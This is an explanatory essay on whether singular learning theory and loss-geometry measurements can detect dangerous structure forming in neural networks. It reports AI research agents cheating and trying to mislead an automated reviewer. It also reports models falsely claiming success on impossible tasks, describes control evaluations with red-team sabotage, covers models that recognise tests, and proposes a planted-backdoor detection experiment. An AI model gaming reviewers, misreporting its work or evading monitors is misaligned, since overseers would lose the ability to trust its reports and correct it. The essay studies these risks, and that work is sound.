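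The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

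### Experiments that nobody can safely run

People who want a theory can accept all these results, but they worry about cases in which the decisive experiment would be dangerous. The most direct test of whether a very capable model would seize control of important systems is to give it a real opportunity, which no responsible developer would do.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue for this reason in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system. They expect safety assessments to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internals and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and somebody must then judge what the results imply for the real system. Whole fields can get such judgements wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely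 believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

Automating the research could make such errors harder to find. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. People could catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they will not always know the right answer to a question about alignment.

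Experimenters have a partial answer in control evaluations, where they assume that a model wants to cause harm and test whether it could succeed despite the safeguards around it. For example, a red team might instruct the model to sabotage software in a sealed environment and see whether monitors catch the sabotage. Capabilities are easier to test than motives, but the model must still show its full ability in the test, and the approach stops providing reassurance once the model can defeat the safeguards.

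Where today's models offer only poor proxy tasks, Google DeepMind's team usually advises waiting for models that allow better ones. Its example is detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words. Waiting makes sense if suitable models arrive early enough for researchers to study them before anyone deploys a dangerous one. Similarly, the critic of singular learning theory argued that methods that rely on a model's internals are hard to test realistically, because nobody has the internals of a model that is scheming as hard as it can. The critic thought substantial progress on such methods would probably require fundamental advances in science.

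A theory might help because researchers could use it to make predictions about a model before its training is finished. But they can test the theory only where experiments are safe, so they would have to trust it under untested conditions. The steam-engine analogy understates this difficulty, since engineers could burst a boiler on purpose at a safe distance.

A theory's advocates could earn it some of that trust by fitting it to small models, publishing risky forecasts of how larger or differently trained models will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and then checking them while the tests are still safe to run. The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than simple extrapolation from earlier test results. A long record of success would be a reason to rely on the theory a little further. That reason would be weaker if the next model were the first able to recognise every test and plan around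 it, because none of the earlier forecasts would have covered such a model.

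## Whether loss geometry detects new structure during training

Developmental interpretability depends on the claim that when a network forms new structure, the shape of the loss around its weights changes measurably. Researchers can already test this claim safely, and have run experiments on networks from 50,000 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from estimates of the local learning coefficient, or from quantities calculated from the same kind of random samples, so it can be no more reliable than that sampling.

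### How to estimate the coefficient

The LLC estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss around a trained network $\theta^*$. To measure that rise, a researcher starts a copy at the same weights and lets it wander nearby. At each step, the copy moves a little way down the gradient of the loss, feels a pull back towards $\theta^*$, and gets a random kick:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(\theta)+\gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\right]+\mathcal N(0,\epsilon).$$

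Here $L_m$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The researcher runs several chains and averages the results.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 20 chains of 200 steps each and an $n\beta$ of about 21.7 for a small language model. With that $n\beta$, an average rise in loss of 0.5 nats gives an estimate of about 11.

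If the sampling steps are too large, the estimate explodes, and if they are too small, the chains end before it settles. If the pull toward the starting point is too weak, a chain can escape to a region with lower loss. The usual choice of $n\beta$ is $n/\log n$, but with a large dataset this requires tiny steps and very long chains, so Hoogland and colleagues replace $n$ with the batch size. Settings that work at the end of training may also fail at earlier checkpoints.

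*The Local Learning Coefficient* compares the estimates with exact values, which are known for deep linear networks. The appropriate step size differed between these networks and between regions of the same parameter space, and some runs with shared settings showed signs of poor sampling. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also notes that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer, so researchers can't check the tuning against it.

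### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learns to fit a linear relation from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes between the boundaries. In the language model they found these:

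| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads start attending to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict that the same token will follow it again. This lets the model complete an unusual surname the second time it appears.

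The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, and they are not obvious in the language model's loss curve. But researchers already knew that this architecture forms induction heads, and the team chose it partly for that reason. Standard measures of attention also show the heads forming. The LLC added a way to divide the training run without first deciding what to look for, but the division depends on how much the researcher smooths the LLC curve and how often she saves checkpoints.

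More surprisingly, the smaller model's estimated LLC fell sharply from step 40,000 to step 320,000 while its predictions on typical inputs kept improving. Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the final normalisation layer had gone to zero and that the model was getting worse at handling unusually large inputs. The loss curve also bends visibly at about step 40,000, but average loss did not reveal this deterioration. The falling LLC gave the team a reason to look, but on its own it only meant that the model was becoming simpler in the theory's sense. A direct test on large inputs then revealed the problem. The team could not fully explain why the LLC fell.

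Two common measures of curvature detected only one of this model's four boundaries. So the LLC outperformed curvature, a simple baseline, although later work on a larger model complicates the comparison.

### Single heads and a circuit nobody had described

An estimate of the local learning coefficient for a whole network mixes everything the network is learning. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) varied the weights of only one attention head at a time. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of data, such as code, to see how much the head mattered there.

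Wang and colleagues applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model. Heads with the same function had LLC curves of similar shape, and a clustering algorithm recovered the types the team had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates tended to have memorised more phrases, while those with lower estimates followed simple rules such as matching brackets. The team has reason to think the estimates rank the heads correctly, even if the values are wrong.

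The team predicted some results in advance. Because code is repetitive, they expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on ordinary text, and heads that memorise phrases of ordinary English to have lower ones. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost the same estimate on ordinary text but different ones on code, which suggested that one of them specialised in patterns common in code. The team then switched off each head in turn and found that the suspected specialist did matter more for repeated punctuation and special characters.

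Wang and colleagues also used the method to find a circuit that nobody had described. When they switched off certain first-layer heads, the results suggested that these heads predicted common phrases throughout training. But when they measured the LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which captures only simpler phrases, the estimates for these heads fell later in training. They guessed that the heads were shifting from predicting simple phrases to supporting heads in the second layer, and worked out when this should happen. To test the guess, they replaced the first-layer heads' output only along the route to one second-layer head. At about the expected time, that head began to rely on the first-layer heads to close nested brackets.

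This is good evidence that loss geometry can help researchers find structure that a standard tool missed. But the structure was harmless, the network was tiny, and researchers needed direct interventions to show what the heads were doing.

### Measuring how components respond to data

A researcher who refines the LLC by data type has to choose the types. Susceptibilities reduce the need to choose, because they measure how a component would respond to each individual example. Let $\phi$ be a quantity of interest, such as how much the loss rises when one head's weights move. Let $\ell_z$ be the loss on a particular example $z$, and $L$ the average loss. Then the susceptibility is

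$$\chi_z=-\operatorname{Cov}\,[\phi,\;\ell_z-L],$$

where the covariance is taken over the randomly drawn parameter settings. Suppose there are two equally likely settings. In the first, $\phi$ is 2 and the loss on $z$ is 1 below average. In the second, $\phi$ is 4 and the loss on $z$ is 1 above average. The covariance is 1, so the susceptibility is −1. Giving the example more weight in the data would favour the first setting and lower the expected value of $\phi$. The researcher learns this without retraining the network.

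*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used susceptibilities to separate groups of attention heads with known functions in a 3-million-parameter transformer. Its main stated limitation was the quality of the sampling. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then grouped tokens in context by the responses they produced in a 14-million-parameter model. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that they were a quirk of the small model. These experiments show that susceptibilities reflect real patterns in language. But because the experiments were mostly on trained models, they provide less evidence about whether susceptibilities can detect new structure as it forms.

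### Using the measurements to choose data

Patterning reweights the training data to produce a chosen structure. It is a stricter test of the measurements because the researcher must make a prediction before training starts.

Wang and Murfet reweighted the training tokens of a 3-million-parameter language model. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They then trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that two different solutions fit perfectly. One solution was to check the nesting, and the other was to check only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets matched. The string ")(" passes the second check but not the first. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the LLC of each solution, then reweighted the data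 to raise the LLC of the solution they didn't want. After retraining on the reweighted data, the proportion of models using each solution changed.

In both cases the researchers knew beforehand what structures to expect. The examples that most influenced which bracket solution the model learned were strings that were nearly nested or had nearly equal counts, and someone who understood both solutions might have picked similar ones by hand. The results show that the measurements can guide a deliberate intervention, but not that anyone can use them to discover an unwanted structure.

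Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers and is used to train chatbots to produce better ones. Such models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, partly because people choose the longer answer more than half the time. The team used a benchmark that separates style from correctness, and tried to produce a model that would do better when the wrong answer had the fancier style and worse when the right answer did.

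After reweighting, accuracy on the hard cases, where the wrong answer looks fancier, rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on the easy cases fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The best published gain from SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders and no retraining, was almost as large at 13.2 points, though on a different model. The main score came from the same benchmark that supplied the target, but patterning lowered the score on a separate validation benchmark by only 1.4 points. The same data weights, without recalculation, also reduced the bias in related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

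As a side effect, the intervention made the model much worse at judging answers to safety-related prompts that deserve a reply rather than a refusal. Because patterning gives every training pair its own weight, Wang, Donoway and Murfet could trace the problem to a small class of pairs, which they confirmed with an ablation. Such a diagnosis would be valuable to a developer. But they measured benchmark losses rather than components of the network, and the bias was already well known. The experiment shows that patterning can correct a fault at a realistic scale when a benchmark already measures it, but doesn't test whether loss geometry can reveal a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

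### A check against a known circuit

The largest language model on which researchers have estimated the LLC seems to be Pythia-6.9B. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used it to study how the LLC relates to a network's compressibility. The introduction to *Embryology of AI*, an interview with Hoogland and Murfet on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, credits their group with detecting important circuits as they formed in models of about that size. But *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that earlier work at this scale studied whole models, or components whose roles nobody had established independently.

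They therefore first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components that Pythia-1B uses to close brackets. For comparison, they then measured the local geometry of all 144 of the model's attention heads and larger processing blocks at 154 checkpoints.

Ji and colleagues first found that, at standard settings, the sampler moved individual weights by several times their normal size and changed the model's predictions. When the samples were pulled toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this, they reflected little besides that pull. The usual estimates for such a model may therefore describe a region far from the trained network. The researchers instead kept only samples that preserved the model's predictions.

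Within that region, the loss was almost exactly a bowl, and the estimate came down to

$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$ and $s$ depends on the sampler's settings. With $s=1000$, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.4995 and one with curvature 0.00001 contributes about 0.005. The formula is in effect a count of the steep directions, with one half for each. If the curvature of the first direction rises tenfold, its contribution goes up to only 0.49995.

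Across the model as a whole, changes in the count tracked changes in each component's importance, measured by switching components off. For the components of the bracket circuit, however, the rank correlation was only 0.09. These components became more important by strengthening directions that were already steep, which barely changes the count.

Total curvature did better, with a median correlation of 0.51 between its changes and those in a component's importance. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, since a component's curvature followed the typical component's importance about as closely as that component's own. The best measure was much simpler and needed no random sampling of the weights. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output slightly up and down and recorded how much the predictions changed. This change correlated at 0.97 with the effect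 of switching the component off, and once they accounted for it, total curvature added almost nothing.

Hoogland and colleagues' earlier comparison may still hold despite these results. A few very steep directions can dominate total curvature, so a count of steep directions can reveal stages that total curvature misses. But on this evidence, the count is a poor way to detect a circuit that grows by strengthening existing structure, though the study covers only one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, ranking components by LLC estimate gave similar results to ranking them by the effect of switching each one off. The correlation was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

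### Many small changes

If many transitions overlap in a large model, as Murfet suggests, each one is hard to find. When the loss falls by 3 nats through 10,000 equal transitions, each contributes only 0.0003 nats. In the podcast, Murfet conceded that nobody really expects to see hundreds of clear steps in the loss curve or in other measurements of a large model. Hoogland and colleagues expect only the big changes, like learning to use examples in the prompt, to show up as separate stages, and a dangerous structure could be much smaller.

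Murfet replies that researchers need instruments they can tune to different parts of the process. Measuring single heads on particular kinds of data does this, and it worked in the two-layer models. In a large model, however, so many measurements are needed that false alarms add up. Ji and colleagues' 144 components and 154 checkpoints already give 22,176 combinations, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 22 false alarms. Ten kinds of data would raise that to about 220. Choosing the data is also a problem. Wang and colleagues knew that code contains a lot of repetition, but nobody has a comparable collection of text that would bring out an unknown bad goal. Susceptibilities help because a researcher can derive the groups from the measurements, but somebody still has to supply examples that engage the structure.

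Ji and colleagues' results also suggest that the components of a large model don't develop very independently. The curvature of most of the 144 components fell and rose on much the same schedule. A monitor would have to subtract this common trend before it could identify an unusual component.

The compute needed to estimate the LLC is a further obstacle. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours to estimate it throughout one training run of the 3-million-parameter model. They found that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same procedure on a billion-parameter model would take about 67,000 GPU-hours. For later runs, they used fewer chains and reduced the time to about 2 hours on Google's specialised chips, which suggests that monitoring could be practical if it doesn't need much precision. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients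 for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that tuning the sampler can require additional compute.

### Slow changes

Structure can also form gradually, as the founders of developmental interpretability feared. In the small language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together before the team could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The team found this by comparing the heads' weights, and the LLC showed no plateau when it began. Pythia-1B slowly learned to match brackets, and by the end of training it chose the right closing bracket only about 60% of the time.

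The method can handle slow change to some extent. Hoogland and colleagues look for pauses between periods of change, which can exist even when the changes themselves are gradual. Researchers can also compare successive checkpoints without looking for a jump, as Ji and colleagues did. In Pythia-1B, the standard sampler's estimates followed the gradual formation of one internal quantity, the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46. None of the measures confined to the neighbourhood of the trained network did. This favours the standard sampler, but its samples had moved so far from the trained network that it is hard to say what feature of the network they were detecting.

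The hard part for a safety team is deciding when to act. A jump gives them a checkpoint to examine, but if a component changes a little every week, they need a threshold for acting. They can set one only if they know how much harmless components normally change.

### A blind test with a planted danger

Developmental interpretability is meant to detect dangerous structures as they form, but so far researchers have mostly found structures that complete phrases, continue repetitions and match brackets. The closest they have found to a harmful structure is the reward model's preference for long answers.

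A more relevant experiment would need two teams. The first would train perhaps 40 models with about a billion parameters each and save frequent checkpoints. In half of them, at a random point in training, it would plant a harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. In the other half, also at a random point, it would plant an equally rare but harmless behavior, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing unusual data. The second team would receive the checkpoints and a sample of ordinary training data, but not the phrase or the planted examples. Before receiving them, it would have to use separate models to fix its sampler settings and its rule for raising an alarm. It would then say which models contained a harmful behavior, when the behavior had formed and which components were responsible.

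Other teams would attempt the same task with simpler tools, using the same computing budget and accepting the same rate of false alarms. They could use the loss on different types of text, the size of the weight changes, linear probes, automated behavioural tests, or Ji and colleagues' method of scaling each component's output. If one of these tools did as well, a developer would have little reason to use the LLC for monitoring.

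The test would be especially hard for loss geometry. Suppose the trigger appears in one example in a million, and disrupting the planted behaviour adds 5 nats of loss on that example. The average loss rises by 0.000005 nats, which adds only about 0.0001 to the LLC at Hoogland and colleagues' setting for the language model. If the measurement data never contain the trigger, the direct contribution is zero. A detector would have to pick up an indirect trace, for instance because the planted behaviour had altered components that the model also uses for ordinary text. The experiment would measure whether such traces are large enough to find. Even if they are, a goal that develops without anyone planting it might not leave a similar trace, but a method that couldn't find the planted behaviour would be a poor choice for finding a subtler one.

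## Whether a macroscopic measure says how a network will behave

Even a detector that found a planted danger would show only that something had formed, and perhaps where. The safety team would still have to work out what the network will do with it. Singular learning theory seems to offer more, because it connects the learning coefficient λ both to which solutions learning favors and to the error on new data. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether λ can therefore be used to predict how a network will behave.

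### Skalse's polynomial

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023) starts from a well-known puzzle. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images, even though large networks can also fit random labels. *Math for AI safety* cites a result that a two-layer network needs only $2n+d$ parameters to fit any labelling of $n$ points with $d$ coordinates, which for 50,000 images of 784 pixels is 100,784. Many functions that fit the training data would therefore fail on new images, and something must keep the network from learning them.

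The answer many readers took from singular learning theory is that learners favour solutions with low λ, that low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse accepts the theorems about λ and the posterior but denies that low λ has to mean a simple function. His counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials. In its corrected form (he had first put the parameters the wrong way round), it is

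$$f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3\theta_4\theta_5+\theta_6\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\,x+\theta_{10}\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\,x^2+\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\,x^3+\theta_{15}\,x^4 .$$

The training data consist of one point, $y=1$ at $x=1$. The constant function $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=x^4$ both fit it, though most people would guess the constant. Setting $\theta_{15}$ to 1 and every other parameter to 0 gives $x^4$. Each of the other 14 parameters then belongs to a product that contains another zero, so varying any one of them leaves the function unchanged. To give the constant, the first five parameters must multiply to 1. Changing any of them, or $\theta_{15}$, changes the function, so only the other nine can vary freely. Skalse concludes that the learner will be biased towards $x^4$ and generalise worse than an ordinary polynomial fit would.

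Counting free directions is not quite the same as calculating λ, however. Suppose the loss measures the distance from the chosen function over a range of inputs. Each of the five coefficients then contributes 1/2 to λ, whether it is a product or a single parameter, so both functions have λ = 5/2. They differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant. The higher multiplicity gives $x^4$ a larger volume of nearly optimal parameters, but this advantage grows slowly. Tightening the loss tolerance from a thousandth to a millionth multiplies the advantage by about 16, whereas a gap of 1 in λ would multiply it by 1,000.

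The example works if each product is replaced with a power of a single parameter, so that the constant term is $\theta_1^5$, the coefficient of $x$ is $\theta_2^4$, and so on down to $\theta_5$ for $x^4$. λ is then about 1.54 for the constant and 1.14 for $x^4$. If the powers run in the opposite order, the constant has the lower λ. The functions are the same and only their encoding in the parameters has changed, so Skalse's main point holds.

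### Two questions about generalisation

Skalse argues more generally that singular learning theory cannot explain why neural networks prefer functions that generalise. A Bayesian learner's preferences depend on its prior and its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to every setting of the parameters, and he thinks the theory abstracts away from both. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, found this puzzling, because λ is calculated from the map, the prior and the data distribution; the polynomial's λ is unusual because its map is unusual.

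Both positions are partly right. Anyone who knows the map can in principle calculate λ for each function. But Watanabe's theorems hold for a huge variety of maps, so we can't use them on their own to predict which functions will have a low λ. Forré suggested that the real complaint was that the theory doesn't currently provide what deep learning researchers want to know.

Murfet, who replied under the original post, separated two questions that people tend to run together:

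- How can a model with far more parameters than it seems to need generalise at all, when classical formulas penalise every parameter?
- Why do neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well on the data people care about?

He thought singular learning theory came close to answering the "how" question, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and about the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. He considered it far from answering the "why" question. It does give that question a sharper form. For a parameter drawn at random from the posterior, the expected loss on new samples is roughly

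$$G(n)=L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the best attainable loss and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much losses vary across the posterior. If $\lambda+\nu$ is 500 and there are a million samples, the second term is 0.0005 nats. The puzzle about neural networks then becomes why all three quantities are low for networks trained on natural data. Murfet said that nobody knew what distinguishes networks from other singular models, or what "natural" means here.

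Skalse replied that he could not have put his own criticism better, and he agreed that the formula was real progress. Murfet accepted that popular accounts of the theory had left some people believing it had solved the "why" question. They also agreed that the theory might explain abrupt changes during training. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about where to look next.

Skalse would directly study the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function it computes. He argues that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and that training behaves roughly like picking at random among the weights that fit the training data. But another reader pointed out that any map with a short description, including the one for polynomials, gives very complex functions only a small share of the parameter space. Networks seem to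 differ in leaving out fewer of the useful simple functions, and Skalse's argument doesn't explain that either.

Hoogland thought the polynomial example was probably pathological, because much the same symmetries are present throughout its parameter space. A neural network also has symmetries that appear only in some parts of its parameter space. For example, a network with one input can have an output that is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide as far as the next joint without changing the function. A function with fewer bends leaves more joints free to slide, so in this example simplicity and low λ go together. Skalse agreed that this was probably true of neural networks, and said that low λ was almost certainly correlated with simplicity in them. He added that, mathematically, the relationship depends on how the parameters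 encode the functions.

Some experimental evidence supports the correlation. *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports training runs of an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Settings that gave a lower estimated λ also gave higher accuracy on test images, although most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero. So λ can carry information about behaviour that the training loss lacks. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) also notes that researchers have established the link between the local coefficient and generalisation only by experiment, and that the theory for the whole-model coefficient covers only Bayesian learning.

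### An input that training never varies

A complete answer to Murfet's "why" question would still concern new samples from the same source. Alignment researchers also worry about inputs of a kind the network has never met, and there a very small model is enough to show the difficulty. Let

$$f(x)=a\,x_1+b\,x_2,$$

and suppose that in every training example $x_2=0$ and the right answer is $x_1$. If the average of $x_1^2$ is 1, the loss is

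$$L(a,b)=(a-1)^2 .$$

The weight $b$ does not affect the training loss. Training fixes $a$ at 1, and λ is 1/2 for any $b$. A network with $b=0$ and one with $b=100$ give the same outputs on the training data, but when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, they output 1 and 101, and the gap grows without limit as $x_2$ increases.

Like λ, sharpness, total curvature and anything else calculated from the nearby training loss will be the same for both networks, because the loss has exactly the same shape around each. Gradient descent never changes $b$, because the gradient with respect to $b$ is always zero. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, would shrink it. If weight decay removed 0.01% of each weight per step, $b$ would fall from 100 to below 0.01 within 100,000 steps. In a large network, however, the weights that determine the response to an unfamiliar input may also improve the response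 to familiar ones, and then weight decay can't simply remove them.

Skalse's polynomial has the same problem. Its single training point constrains only the sum of the five coefficients, so λ measured on that point alone is 1/2 for every solution. Two of these solutions are the constant 1 and $x^4$, which give 1 and 16 at $x=2$.

Hoogland suggested, as an ambitious possibility, that the loss landscape might contain all the relevant information. Skalse at first granted that, with unlimited data, the landscape would at least determine what each parameter setting does on the training distribution. He later corrected himself because the loss is an average. A classifier that confuses some cats with foxes can have the same loss as one that confuses some dogs with wolves. Unless the loss is recorded separately for each input, even a perfect map of the landscape would not show which mistakes a network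 makes.

### Measuring on other data

The best reply is that an auditor can measure λ on a distribution other than the training data, much as Wang and colleagues did when they measured attention heads on code. λ depends on both the network and the data distribution, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) stresses that older intuitions based on counting parameters miss the dependence on data.

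In the small example, suppose she collects data in which $x_2$ varies independently of $x_1$, with an average square of 1, and the right answer is still $x_1$. The average loss is now 0 for the network with $b=0$ and 10,000 for the one with $b=100$. This tells the two networks apart, but it is an ordinary test that doesn't require λ.

If she doesn't know the right answers, she can use the network's own outputs as the reference. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) extends local volume measurements in this direction, replacing the loss with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions lies from another. For the small example, a perturbed network with weights $a'$ and $b'$ lies at a squared distance of

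$$(a'-a)^2+(b'-b)^2$$

from the original, and λ is 1. The rise from 1/2 to 1 is informative, since it reveals that the new data engage a weight the training data never touched. But λ is 1 for $b=0$ and for $b=100$ alike. To learn which network she has, the auditor must run it or read the weight.

She must also have thought of varying $x_2$. The geometry helps somewhat, because she can sample nearby parameter settings with the same training loss and look for inputs on which they disagree. In the example, settings with different values of $b$ disagree whenever $x_2$ is not zero, which shows that training did not determine the behaviour there. But she still needs candidate inputs to try. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no features are always off in training, and that a harmful behaviour appears only when a particular three of them are on. A computer could check all 161,700 sets of three. If the behaviour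 needs ten features, there are about 17 trillion sets, and real inputs don't come with a list of features.

Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (2025), written at a company that works on interpretability, tries to do without a chosen distribution. Its measure of volume counts only parameter settings that agree with a reference predictor to within $\epsilon$ on every input that might occur, where the usual measure asks for agreement on average over the training distribution. If $C(\epsilon)$ is the number of bits needed to single out that volume, the total error of a Bayesian learner over $n$ predictions satisfies

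$$\text{learner's error}\le\text{reference's error}+n\epsilon+C(\epsilon).$$

This holds even if the inputs change completely along the way. In the small example, the new measure would include the information needed to specify $b$. To keep the output within 0.1 of the right answer when $x_2$ can be as large as 1, $b$ must be within about 0.1 of zero. If the prior spreads $b$ evenly between −100 and 100, narrowing it to that range takes about 10 bits, which the training loss does not reflect.

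In exchange, the bound is looser for any single input. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $C=1{,}000$ bits, a learner could lose up to 2,000 bits more than the reference over a million predictions. That is a tiny average loss, but it allows about 300 occasions on which the learner gave the true answer only a 1% chance. The bound also applies to a learner that keeps updating as the answers arrive, whereas a deployed network usually has fixed weights. Someone still has to specify which inputs might occur, although that is easier than giving their probabilities. Goodfire leaves open whether anyone can estimate the new volume for a real network.

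### What the theories predict and what alignment needs

| A macroscopic theory can give | An alignment researcher asks | What might connect them |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss of a planned run | Which skills and faults will come with it | A theory of which patterns in the data account for which part of the loss |
| The time at which a stage begins | What has formed and what it does | Interventions on the components involved |
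| λ on a stated distribution | Which of several equally accurate solutions the network uses | Knowledge of which functions have low λ for this architecture and data |
| Expected error on similar data | Conduct under new conditions | A list of what can change, and a bound or test for each change |
| Nothing direct | Goals and deception | A way to identify goals and beliefs inside the network |

The gap about timing looks the easiest to close, and researchers have already closed it in small cases. For example, Hoogland and colleagues used the fall in λ to tell when to look at their smaller transformer, then found what had changed by inspecting it directly. Susceptibilities may shorten that inspection, since they connect a component to the examples that affect it.

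A theory of data could help with new conditions by identifying what the training data never separate. In the button and lamp example, a developer could then cut the wire in some of the training runs without knowing anything about the network's internals. The theory would also have to explain which solutions are simple for a particular architecture. Skalse thinks it fairly likely that the choice of architecture affects whether a model learns goal-directed behaviour. Hoogland expects most details of the architecture to make little difference to what networks learn, just as most microscopic details make little difference near a phase transition in physics. If Hoogland is right, results from small, well-studied models would carry over to large ones much more readily.

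Goals are harder to determine than behaviour, because even complete knowledge of behaviour may not be enough to identify them. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks the highway as the customer's address. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of blocking the road would do the same. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's goal is known and the agent is nearly optimal, its responses to enough changes in its environment reveal an approximate causal model of that environment. If the goal is also unknown, many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

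A number calculated from the average training loss contains far less information than a full record of a network's behaviour, so making it more accurate will not reveal the network's goal. Researchers would have to identify the goal another way, for example by finding an internal variable that changes what the network pursues when they alter it. They could then use a macroscopic measure to detect, with little compute, when that variable forms or changes in later training runs, provided they restricted the measure to the components that carry the variable and to data on which the network uses it.

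## From the typical network to the one that is deployed

A claim about typical behaviour has to refer to some population, and theories of learning refer to at least three:

- the inputs that a model meets
- the posterior over parameters
- the networks that a developer would get by repeating a training run with different random seeds.

Scaling laws describe typical training runs, and Watanabe's formula for the expected loss averages over both inputs and the posterior, but a company deploys many copies of a single network.

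### When 99% of runs are safe

Suppose a theory shows that 99% of training runs with a certain recipe produce a safe network, and 1% produce one that sabotages its users' work. A company does one run and deploys a million copies of the result. The copies all have the same weights, so either all of them are bad or none of them is. If each copy instead had an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 10,000 would be bad, and the company would almost certainly see one among the first 500.

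The 99% figure describes the recipe. For this particular network it leaves a 1% chance of disaster, and only a measurement on the network itself can change that. If the measurement gives the result $r$, Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid r)}{P(\text{safe}\mid r)}=\frac{P(r\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(r\mid\text{safe})}\times\frac{1}{99}.$$

Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe networks and 5% of safe ones. If a network passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the alarm goes off, the chance rises to about 15%. But if unsafe networks recognise the test and pass it as often as safe ones do, the chance stays at 1%.

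Even the 1% applies only to a run picked at random. Suppose the company trains 100 small networks and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, and unsafe networks score higher because they cheat. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is unsafe, in which case the company will choose an unsafe one.

### How far apart the runs end up

This matters because training runs can end in different places. Their average loss is often nearly the same, but D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers differed much more on unfamiliar inputs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the classic demonstration for language models. It fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentences like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on a test of whether the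 copies knew that a sentence may not stay true when its subject and object are swapped.

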